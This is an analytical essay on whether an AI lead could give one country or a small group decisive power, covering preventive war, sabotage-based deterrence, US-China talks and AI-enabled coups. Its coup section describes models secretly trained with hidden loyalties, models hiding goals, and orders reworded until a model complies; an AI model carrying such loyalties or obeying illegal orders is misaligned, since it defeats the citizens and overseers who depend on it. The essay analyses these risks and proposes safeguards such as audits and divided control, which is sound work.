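Nuclear weapons also protect a country's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon thinks the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize disputed territory, just as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China gained much better targeting first, it might be able to disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground. Threatening retaliation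 also does little to stop a leading country from outgrowing its rivals without attacking them.

### A follower that is only slightly behind

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether an AI lead is decisive may depend on how far behind the rival is. They suppose that AI passes through numbered capability levels. A country with AI at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but gain no decisive advantage over one at level 29, whose slightly worse sensors, defences and cyber tools might be good enough. People who want to win the race often seem to assume instead that at some level, AI lets its owner dominate everyone below that level.

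Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a lead of 15 levels would be hard to get. One is theft. Security specialists rate AI companies on a five-point scale, where level 5 means a company can keep out a major state's best-funded spies. They report that the companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 and couldn't reach 4 or 5 within a few months. Rivals might also sabotage the leader's data centres. Even without interference, the leader might not be able to manufacture enough weapons, because progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

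An intelligence explosion could quickly produce a large gap between the leader and its rivals, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. If that happened, no country would have a decisive strategic advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that the winner of a race would benefit, though a loss of control could harm everyone else too.

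They express the whole argument as a game in which two countries each choose whether to race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one of them, called the first country here, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| First country's choice | If the other does not race | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

The original numbers form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because it may not bring domination.

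They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their revised numbers show only that it is no longer strictly dominant. A country does equally well either way if its rival holds back, and it still does better by racing if its rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would race. Their case against racing therefore depends on two other claims they make. One is that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, so the two choices aren't independent. The other, which they hold only tentatively, is that a catastrophe such as human extinction could be worse than domination by a rival, which would make a mutual race the worst outcome in the table.

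### Other ways the balance could shift

Conquest isn't the only way AI could change the balance of power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could affect competition between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
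- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

Being ahead in AI could reduce a country's power, because losing control of the AI would weaken the leader and not its rival, at least at first. Even when AGI works as intended, the country that has it must find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS expects that this will sometimes be unworkable.

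The study divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. A decisive advantage would have to come from the third phase, just as a decisive nuclear advantage would have had to come from the years before 1949. But the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't see it arrive. A government could then be in the third phase without knowing it, and miss its chance or fail to notice the danger. The study recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the country that is behind has a fair chance of ending the third phase early.

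RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) introduces a study of eight possible futures, whose outcomes depend heavily on how many actors develop AGI. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

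In the 1990s the United States had no equal in wealth or conventional military strength, and it expanded its alliances over Russia's objections. It still could not invade Russia, because Russia kept its nuclear forces even as its economy collapsed. An AI lead might likewise give a country great influence but leave a firm limit on its use of force. That would be much less than Bostrom's "complete world domination", though it could matter a great deal to countries without nuclear weapons.

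### How large a lead would be enough?

Nobody in this debate has calculated the lead that a country would need, but their arguments imply very different answers.

| Argument | Lead needed to dominate a nuclear-armed rival | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A couple of years, or possibly months in a fast intelligence explosion | The leader can turn research into usable weapons faster than the rival can adapt |
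| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | A gap of many capability levels, with no set length in time | The leader can prevent theft and sabotage and keep control of its AI |
| Fearon | No likely lead would be enough | The rival keeps its nuclear forces well protected |

Most estimates put the American lead over China in AI at between a few months and nine months in late 2026. That is much shorter than the lead of a couple of years in Aschenbrenner's main argument. It would be enough only in his fastest scenario, in which AI gives its owner a decisive capability almost as soon as the AI exists.

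The lead required also depends on what the follower does with its nuclear forces. China, for example, is rapidly expanding its arsenal. In the arithmetic above, a leader that destroyed 99 percent of a rival's 200 weapons and intercepted 90 percent of the rest had an 18 percent chance of being hit by at least one. If the rival had 1,000 weapons, that chance would rise to 63 percent, even with no improvement in its AI.

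## Would rivals attack before the gap became decisive?

A country that expects to fall far behind could attack while it still has a good chance of winning, rather than wait and build more warheads. A war would hurt the leader too, so the leader would have good reason to offer a deal. But it might be unable to convince the follower that it would keep the deal once it was stronger.

### The commitment problem

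War destroys lives and property, so two countries can in principle always find a settlement that would leave both better off than fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why they sometimes fight anyway. One answer is that countries bluff about their strength and misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem. Nobody can force a country to keep its word, so its promises are credible only if it will still want to keep them later. A rising power can promise to be generous in the future, but by then it will be strong enough to demand more.

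In Fearon's account, a declining country fights because it would have to accept a worse peace once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. The United States didn't fear an Iraqi invasion when it went to war over Kuwait in 1991. Fearon thinks it wanted to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to have great bargaining power. An AI leader that outgrew everyone else peacefully could give its rivals a similar motive to attack.

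*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows when a bargain can't prevent such a war. Suppose a leader and a follower are dividing a prize worth 1 per period. Both value next period's share at nine-tenths of this period's, so owning the whole prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war would settle ownership permanently but reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The two are equally strong today, so fighting now gives the follower an average of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, worth 4.0 in total.

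Suppose the leader is about to gain an advantage that will cut the follower's chance of winning to 0.1. The leader can offer the follower the whole prize this period, which is worth 1. From next period on, the leader could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves the follower at most 0.2 per period, worth 2 when it starts and 1.8 today. The best credible peace is therefore worth 2.8 to the follower, less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights. If the two could bind themselves to share the prize equally forever, each would get 5.

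| Follower's later chance of winning | Cost of war to each side per period | Value to the follower of war now | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | War |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.5 | A bargain exists |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | A bargain exists |

A smaller shift leaves the follower enough bargaining power to make peace worthwhile. Peace is also more likely when war would be more destructive, because fighting is then less attractive to the follower now and to the leader later. Powell's general condition is that war follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, the part of the prize's value that neither side could secure by fighting. In the first row, the leader's value from war rises from 4 to 8. The 8 is worth 7.2 today, so the shift is 3.2, which is larger than the surplus of 10 − 4 − 4 = 2.

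The two sides may fail to reach a bargain even when one exists, and a leader that bargains hard can make even a small shift dangerous. The "best credible peace" gives the follower everything that the two save by not fighting later. In Fearon's version, the rising power sets the terms and keeps those savings. Peace would then be worth only 3.7 to the follower in the second row and 1.0 in the third, and the follower would fight in all three cases.

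The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the follower's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in four equal steps instead of one. The follower can keep the whole prize for four periods and take 0.2 per period after that, which is worth about 4.75, more than war. Neither side ever does better by fighting than by waiting. A slow shift can therefore prevent war, but the follower still ends up with only a fifth of the prize.

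An intelligence explosion would be the most dangerous kind of shift in power, because it could be both large and fast. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

### How often has this caused wars?

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its future strength against Austrian interests in the Balkans, but no one would have believed it.

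Yet Fearon doesn't think this fear produced the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and fear of the future made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't. The United States also faced the end of its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and decided against preventive war. A declining advantage gives leaders a reason to fight, but they sometimes decide not to.

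A rival would have more reason to attack early if striking first brought an advantage. In Powell's model, suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize. If a country's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked first, at least one side would gain by attacking, however the prize is divided. AI could create such an advantage if it made a surprise cyberattack much more effective. But the advantage alone may not be enough to start a war. European leaders in 1914 believed that attacking first brought large benefits, yet Fearon points out that they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then.

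### Uncertain and hidden shifts

The example assumes that both sides know exactly how power will shift, but no government knows that about AI. Suppose the follower thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5, and that the best credible peace is worth 6.4 if it stays at 0.5. The follower should attack only if it thinks the fall is more than two-thirds likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that standard models predict too many wars because they leave out this uncertainty.

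*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) studies technologies that could shift the balance of power. When only one side has the technology, war is more likely if the other side is likely to acquire it and the resulting shift would be large and durable. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one has a better chance of getting it than the other. The second case fits the competition for AGI, since the United States seems to be ahead. The finding about durability also suggests that war is less likely if governments believe followers can catch up, because they have less reason to risk a war over an advantage they expect to disappear soon.

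Secrecy makes a preventive attack more likely. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a country can choose not to make. If its rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the country from making it, and peace prevails. If they can't, the country may try to finish a weapon before they find out, and they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but it found no stockpiles.

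Most real programmes are partly visible. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another's nuclear programme imperfectly and waits to attack until success seems imminent. Depending on chance, it may attack in time, wait too long and be surprised by a finished weapon, or attack when the programme was not close to success. AI development is also only partly visible. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and anyone can test a public model, but neither shows what an unreleased model can do or how close its developer is to a breakthrough.

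### Deterrence by sabotage

A follower might be able to stop a dangerous AI project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another by threatening to disable such projects. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not begin one.

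They describe a ladder of increasingly aggressive actions:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, because AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. A developer could bury its data centre, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it, and rivals could attack before the building was finished.

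MAIM fits the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which rivals can see an investment and threaten to stop it. The threat is also more believable because a state loses less by sabotage than by war. But unlike in nuclear deterrence, where a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, a state under MAIM has to act first, based on its own estimate of what a rival's project will become.

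That estimate requires a red line, and there is no obvious place to draw one in AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research in which AI assists people. But METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, and a laboratory could move from assistance to autonomy one task at a time. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which a state makes a series of small demands that each strengthen it. The other state never fights, because no single demand is worth a war. An AI leader that advanced in small steps could likewise become dangerous to its rivals without any single step provoking an attack.

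Hendrycks and colleagues say that defining thresholds and watching rival projects are among the hard parts of their strategy. They propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building a dangerous model. Without inspections, a state might attack a data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

Sabotage can also be too hard to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so sabotage can pass for an accident. This lowers the risk of retaliation but weakens deterrence, because a developer that blames its own software for a failure will try again. The developer could also mistake a real fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. The saboteur, meanwhile, may not know whether the sabotage worked.

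The data centres a rival would need to attack may become harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a project that first needed 27 data centres could fit into one. The most advanced projects would probably still need enormous sites, since developers keep increasing the compute they use. But a rival that wanted to stop the leader from gaining a particular capability would have to watch more and smaller sites each year. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy a finished model if its owner has a copy elsewhere.

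Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult by improving surveillance and cyberdefence. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking, the threat of attack would rest on missiles alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Their own examples give some reason to doubt that a state would carry one out against a great power. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb, but didn't.

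If AI does harden its own defences, a follower that relies on sabotage has to act early, while sabotage still works. But that is when the follower has the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous. MAIM therefore looks more likely to delay a race than to settle it. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the standoff as temporary and want states to use the time to agree on how to check one another's projects.

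Experts disagree widely about whether rivals would attack before the gap became decisive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and colleagues (2025) among those who consider it least likely.

### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use AI to destroy them even if it could. They call this strategy restraint. It is meant to protect the United States, because a war with another great power would do the country enormous harm even if it won.

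In the worked example with the large shift, the follower would accept peace if the leader could credibly promise it slightly more than a third of the prize per period after the first. Once the leader was strong, it could break the promise and demand 0.8 of the prize per period instead of about two-thirds, a gain worth around 1.3 in total. If the penalty for doing so were larger than that, the leader would keep its promise and both sides would avoid the war. But a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to take everything with almost no losses. It would then gain about 3.3 by breaking the promise, so the penalty would have to be much larger.

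Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's aims change. A new president might not share the old one's restraint, or the same president might become more ambitious once domination became possible.

A leading country can't do much to reassure its rivals by spending money to show good intentions. In other crises, an expensive action can be informative because only a determined country would take it. Here, an aggressive leading country has more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained one does, because it plans to dominate everyone later. It would therefore spend at least as much to look harmless. A public promise works better in theory, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters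 might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States.

The leader could instead hand over something valuable that it would lose by attacking. Patell and Guest suggest placing many AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and the United States might recover them by force. The host could reduce that risk by destroying them at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

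A stronger form of reassurance would make an attack technically impossible. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest find several weaknesses in these ideas. Developers can't yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would have to verify both that the known systems had these limits and that the United States had no secret systems without them. A restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor, or invent something seemingly harmless that the military could turn into a weapon. Weapons that fire only in self-defence would also need a reliable way to recognise an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it.

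More ordinary measures would be easier to adopt but less convincing. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one, and the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes that use AI. Even these could backfire, because new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons were close. The promises would also need to cover private companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

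Restraint is more promising if rivals aren't sure they are in danger. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. If a rival gave each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before it, it would put the danger at one in eight. A modest signal might then be enough to prevent an attack. The rival might also need reassurance for only a few years if it expected to catch up.

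The follower can make the leader's signals more informative too. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that uses measures short of war to limit a rising state's power. These measures reduce what an aggressive rising state can gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, the signals are informative enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large, unless the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

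### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese statement used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

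After Trump met President Xi again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

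A working channel could prevent some of the mistaken attacks in Bas and Coe's model. If a Chinese data centre failed and the government suspected sabotage, it could ask before retaliating. The channel would do much less to solve the commitment problem, because talks today can't bind a country that becomes much stronger later. The channel also might not outlast a change of government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that the channel didn't survive the change of administration in Washington.

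## Who would hold the power inside the leading country?

Advanced AI could change who governs the leading country and how hard they are to remove. A president, a group of officials or a company's chief executive might control the technology, while most citizens would have less power than they do now. Rivals have little reason to rely on a country's promises if a different kind of government may soon be in charge.

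Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce something to tax. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn someone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI able to do all this work would remove that check, because a ruler would no longer need anyone's support.

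Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officers, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing it, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 comply is about 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace the officers, they will probably all respond the same way, so the chance that all 20 comply is close to 90 percent. The same uniformity could also stop a coup, because a model that refused such orders 99 times in 100 would be a stronger check than the officers, although a plotter could keep rewording the order until the model accepted it.

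### How AI could make a coup easier

Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. They have been rare in established democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to do the same. Plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as they could keep other units from intervening. Davidson and his co-authors describe three developments that might let a much smaller group, or even one person, seize power.

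One possibility is AI that obeys a particular leader above everything else. Heads of state often command the armed forces, so a president could ask for military robots that follow presidential orders without seeming to do anything improper. This is dangerous when the orders are illegal. Somebody has to decide in advance what the robots do if the president and the courts disagree about the law, and commanders may not want machines to make that judgement. A war, or the fear of one, could lead a government to deploy the robots before anyone has decided this.

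Even without robots, obedient AI could weaken a democracy. Governments seldom use some of their legal powers because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them watch far more people or prosecute their opponents for minor offences. It would also replace officials who might have refused to take part.

Another possibility is hidden loyalty, in which a model appears to serve an institution but its developer has trained it to advance somebody else's interests. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Forethought thought that the deception in existing models was basic and easy to discover, and that giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty would take too much technical work to go unnoticed. But if AI did the research, a chief executive could order that work without any employee knowing. Each generation of models could then pass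 the loyalty on to the next, including the systems that an army eventually bought. The people who might have noticed the change could have left the developer before the army tested those systems.

A few people might also get exclusive access to the most capable AI. No single company has had such access, since the leading American developers were still within a few months of one another in 2026. A small group inside one company could get it more easily. Developers have good reasons to keep their most dangerous models from the public and from most of their own staff, and fewer employees would need access once AI did the research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models internally, describes a hypothetical coup that starts when an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model.

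These developments would reinforce one another. A president with private access to the best AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeyed every instruction could use it to build hidden loyalties into the next model. If the country were far enough ahead of its rivals, whoever took it over might also be able to dominate the rest of the world.

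The argument depends on AI outperforming the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. Obedient or secretly loyal AI also has limited use for a plotter until governments and armies rely on it, and robots still can't replace most soldiers.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends a combination of rules, technical checks and divided control.

| Danger | Main safeguards | Main difficulty |
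|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Train AI to follow the law, and divide control of military AI among several officials | The law may be unclear in a crisis |
| Hidden loyalties | Let independent auditors inspect models, training data and code, and use several suppliers for military AI | The auditors may have weaker AI than the developer |
| Exclusive access | Disclose what internal models can do, and share their abilities with more people | Some abilities are dangerous to share |

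If an AI capability is too risky to share with the public, a company could give access to its own staff, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. It could also log how its executives use AI and have several people review the records, because a pattern of requests may look harmful even when a single request does not.

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup might be powerful enough to remove these safeguards first. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so modest obstacles could prevent most attempts. Other powerful people would also resist losing their share of control. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, everyone has a reason to support protections now. The last argument is least persuasive to the people who most need restraining, such as a sitting president or the head of a leading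 AI company, because they can guess fairly well who will be in that position.

### How likely is rule by a few people?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so AI reliably does what its controllers intend. If superintelligence were 80 percent likely to arrive this century, and developers then had a 60 percent chance of solving alignment, the chance of all three happening would be about 11 percent.

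Heads of government are involved in more than half of the 23 percent. In the most likely scenarios, either an autocratic state pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democracy's elected leader allies with one of the top AI companies. Company leaders without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because a company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

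The figures combine direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Breaking a question into parts can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but it doesn't add evidence about the parts. It can also magnify small disagreements. If a route to power requires four steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, the whole route has a 24 percent chance, but at 60 percent per step that falls to 13 percent. The essay gives wide ranges partly for this reason, and its 23 percent is best read as one informed person's judgement that the risk is substantial.

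The ranking of heads of government above company leaders deserves more weight than the percentages, because people can check the reason for it against events. Governments already have armies, courts and the power to tax, whereas, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output.

### Could a company overpower its own government?

Cotra thinks the leading company could overcome that disadvantage if AI progress became fast enough to turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws as quickly as other people's AI finds them. Police forces and armies may come to need AI for protection in the same way. If one company's AI were far better than anyone else's, the government might have to rely on that AI for protection against the company itself.

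The company could then sell the government AI systems that obeyed the company's chief executive. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Having several companies with similarly capable AI would help prevent this, but Cotra notes that a close race leaves developers less time to make their AI safe, and that governments would find it hard to create such a balance.

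She is more interested in two other remedies. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would stop a company from keeping a secret advantage, but a company with a dangerous model would have to either sell it or not use it at all. A company could also comply and still keep most of the benefit by running a million copies for itself and selling access to a few thousand, so the rule would need to cover compute as well as models.

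Her other remedy would require companies to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. This would help against an illegal seizure of power, but much less against a leader who could change the law or get the courts to interpret it favourably. Both remedies would need an outside body to check that companies complied.

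Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks it is much more likely that the government will partly or fully nationalise AI companies. The executive branch might then decide which models companies could release and what goals those models were trained to pursue. This would prevent a company from overpowering the state, but it would also bring a president closer to the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

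Much depends on whether officials learn of a company's advantage in time to act. The American government showed that it could act quickly in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. But those models were on sale, so officials knew about them. A company that kept its strongest model secret might have several months before the government understood what the model could do.

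### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between the American government and Anthropic began in January 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's wording, and it refused on February 26.

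Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Anthropic sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against it two to one on September 25, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

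On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

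The dispute supports the view that a government has strong means of resisting a company. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic without having to show that the company was hostile, and Anthropic's main recourse was to ask other parts of the state to intervene. But the Pentagon could turn to other developers with similar models. In Cotra's scenario there would be no adequate substitute, so excluding the leading company would leave the government defenceless. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of who would win if one company were far ahead.

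The Pentagon's break with Anthropic also shows a weakness in one of Forethought's safeguards. Forethought recommends that AI companies write limits on government use into their contracts, partly because a government can't change those terms by itself. The Pentagon couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could drop the company. Such limits may hold only if every capable supplier insists on them, and suppliers have less reason to do so after seeing Anthropic lose a customer.

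The government was also reasonably concerned that an army dependent on AI would be vulnerable if the supplier could change how the AI behaved. The same fear motivates the safeguards against hidden loyalties. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a private company decide how the army fights. But an "any lawful use" clause permits whatever the law has not yet forbidden, and Congress may take years to regulate a new technology.

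In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". But so far it has taken place largely in public and in the courts, and neither side has gained control of the other. A dispute over secret models might leave no record for a judge to examine.

### Who controls what AI companies need?

Governments also have power over AI companies because the companies depend on chips, machines and minerals that few suppliers sell. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this dependence with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, so a score of 1,000 corresponds to ten suppliers and 10,000 to one. American regulators consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

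| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing, by country | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production, by country | About 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |

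Models are the least concentrated layer of the supply chain, though they get most of the public attention. Higher prices for a scarce input would barely raise the cost of the finished product, because each input is a small part of that cost. The danger is that a supplier, or the government that regulates it, might stop deliveries. Antitrust authorities can do little about this, since many suppliers are abroad or state-controlled.

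The bottlenecks make it harder for a company to build up overwhelming computing power in secret. They constrain a president less, because a president could seize chips already in the country and wouldn't need new ones for some time. This difference gives some support to nonplus's view that heads of government are the greater danger.

The low score for models is less reassuring than it looks. It measures how customers divide their use among companies, so it wouldn't change if one company developed a vastly better model and didn't release it. The score also counts each company as a single supplier, whether thousands of employees have a say in how it uses its AI or only one person does.

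The concentration of mineral supply is at least partly reversible. Akimitsu finds that deposits are more widely spread than refining for every mineral with reported reserves. Other countries could build refineries, though they might not have time to do so during rapid AI progress.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose most of their power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to function. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labour. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output.

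If AI replaces human labour, companies will have less reason to pay people, and people will have less money to influence what companies make. Competition would drive the change even if nobody wanted it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster firms that don't. Students and employers would also invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would make replacing people even easier.

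Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. Suppose ordinary people receive 60 percent of a country's income, and their income grows by 3 percent a year while the rest of the country's income grows by 20 percent. After 20 years people are about 80 percent richer, but their share of the total has fallen to about 7 percent. They might not notice or mind this relative loss. In an absolute loss, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

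A state that gets its money from taxing AI companies has less need to keep its citizens productive and content, so it could become less accountable to them. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that depend on oil or mineral revenue tend to become less accountable. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they are in place beforehand. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, so its example only partly applies to a country that doesn't need its citizens' labor.

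In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an outcome between a coup and this impersonal drift. Elections continue, and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits, but a small group decides foreign policy, directs investment and shapes what people believe. Nobody has broken the law, so AI trained to refuse illegal orders wouldn't prevent this.

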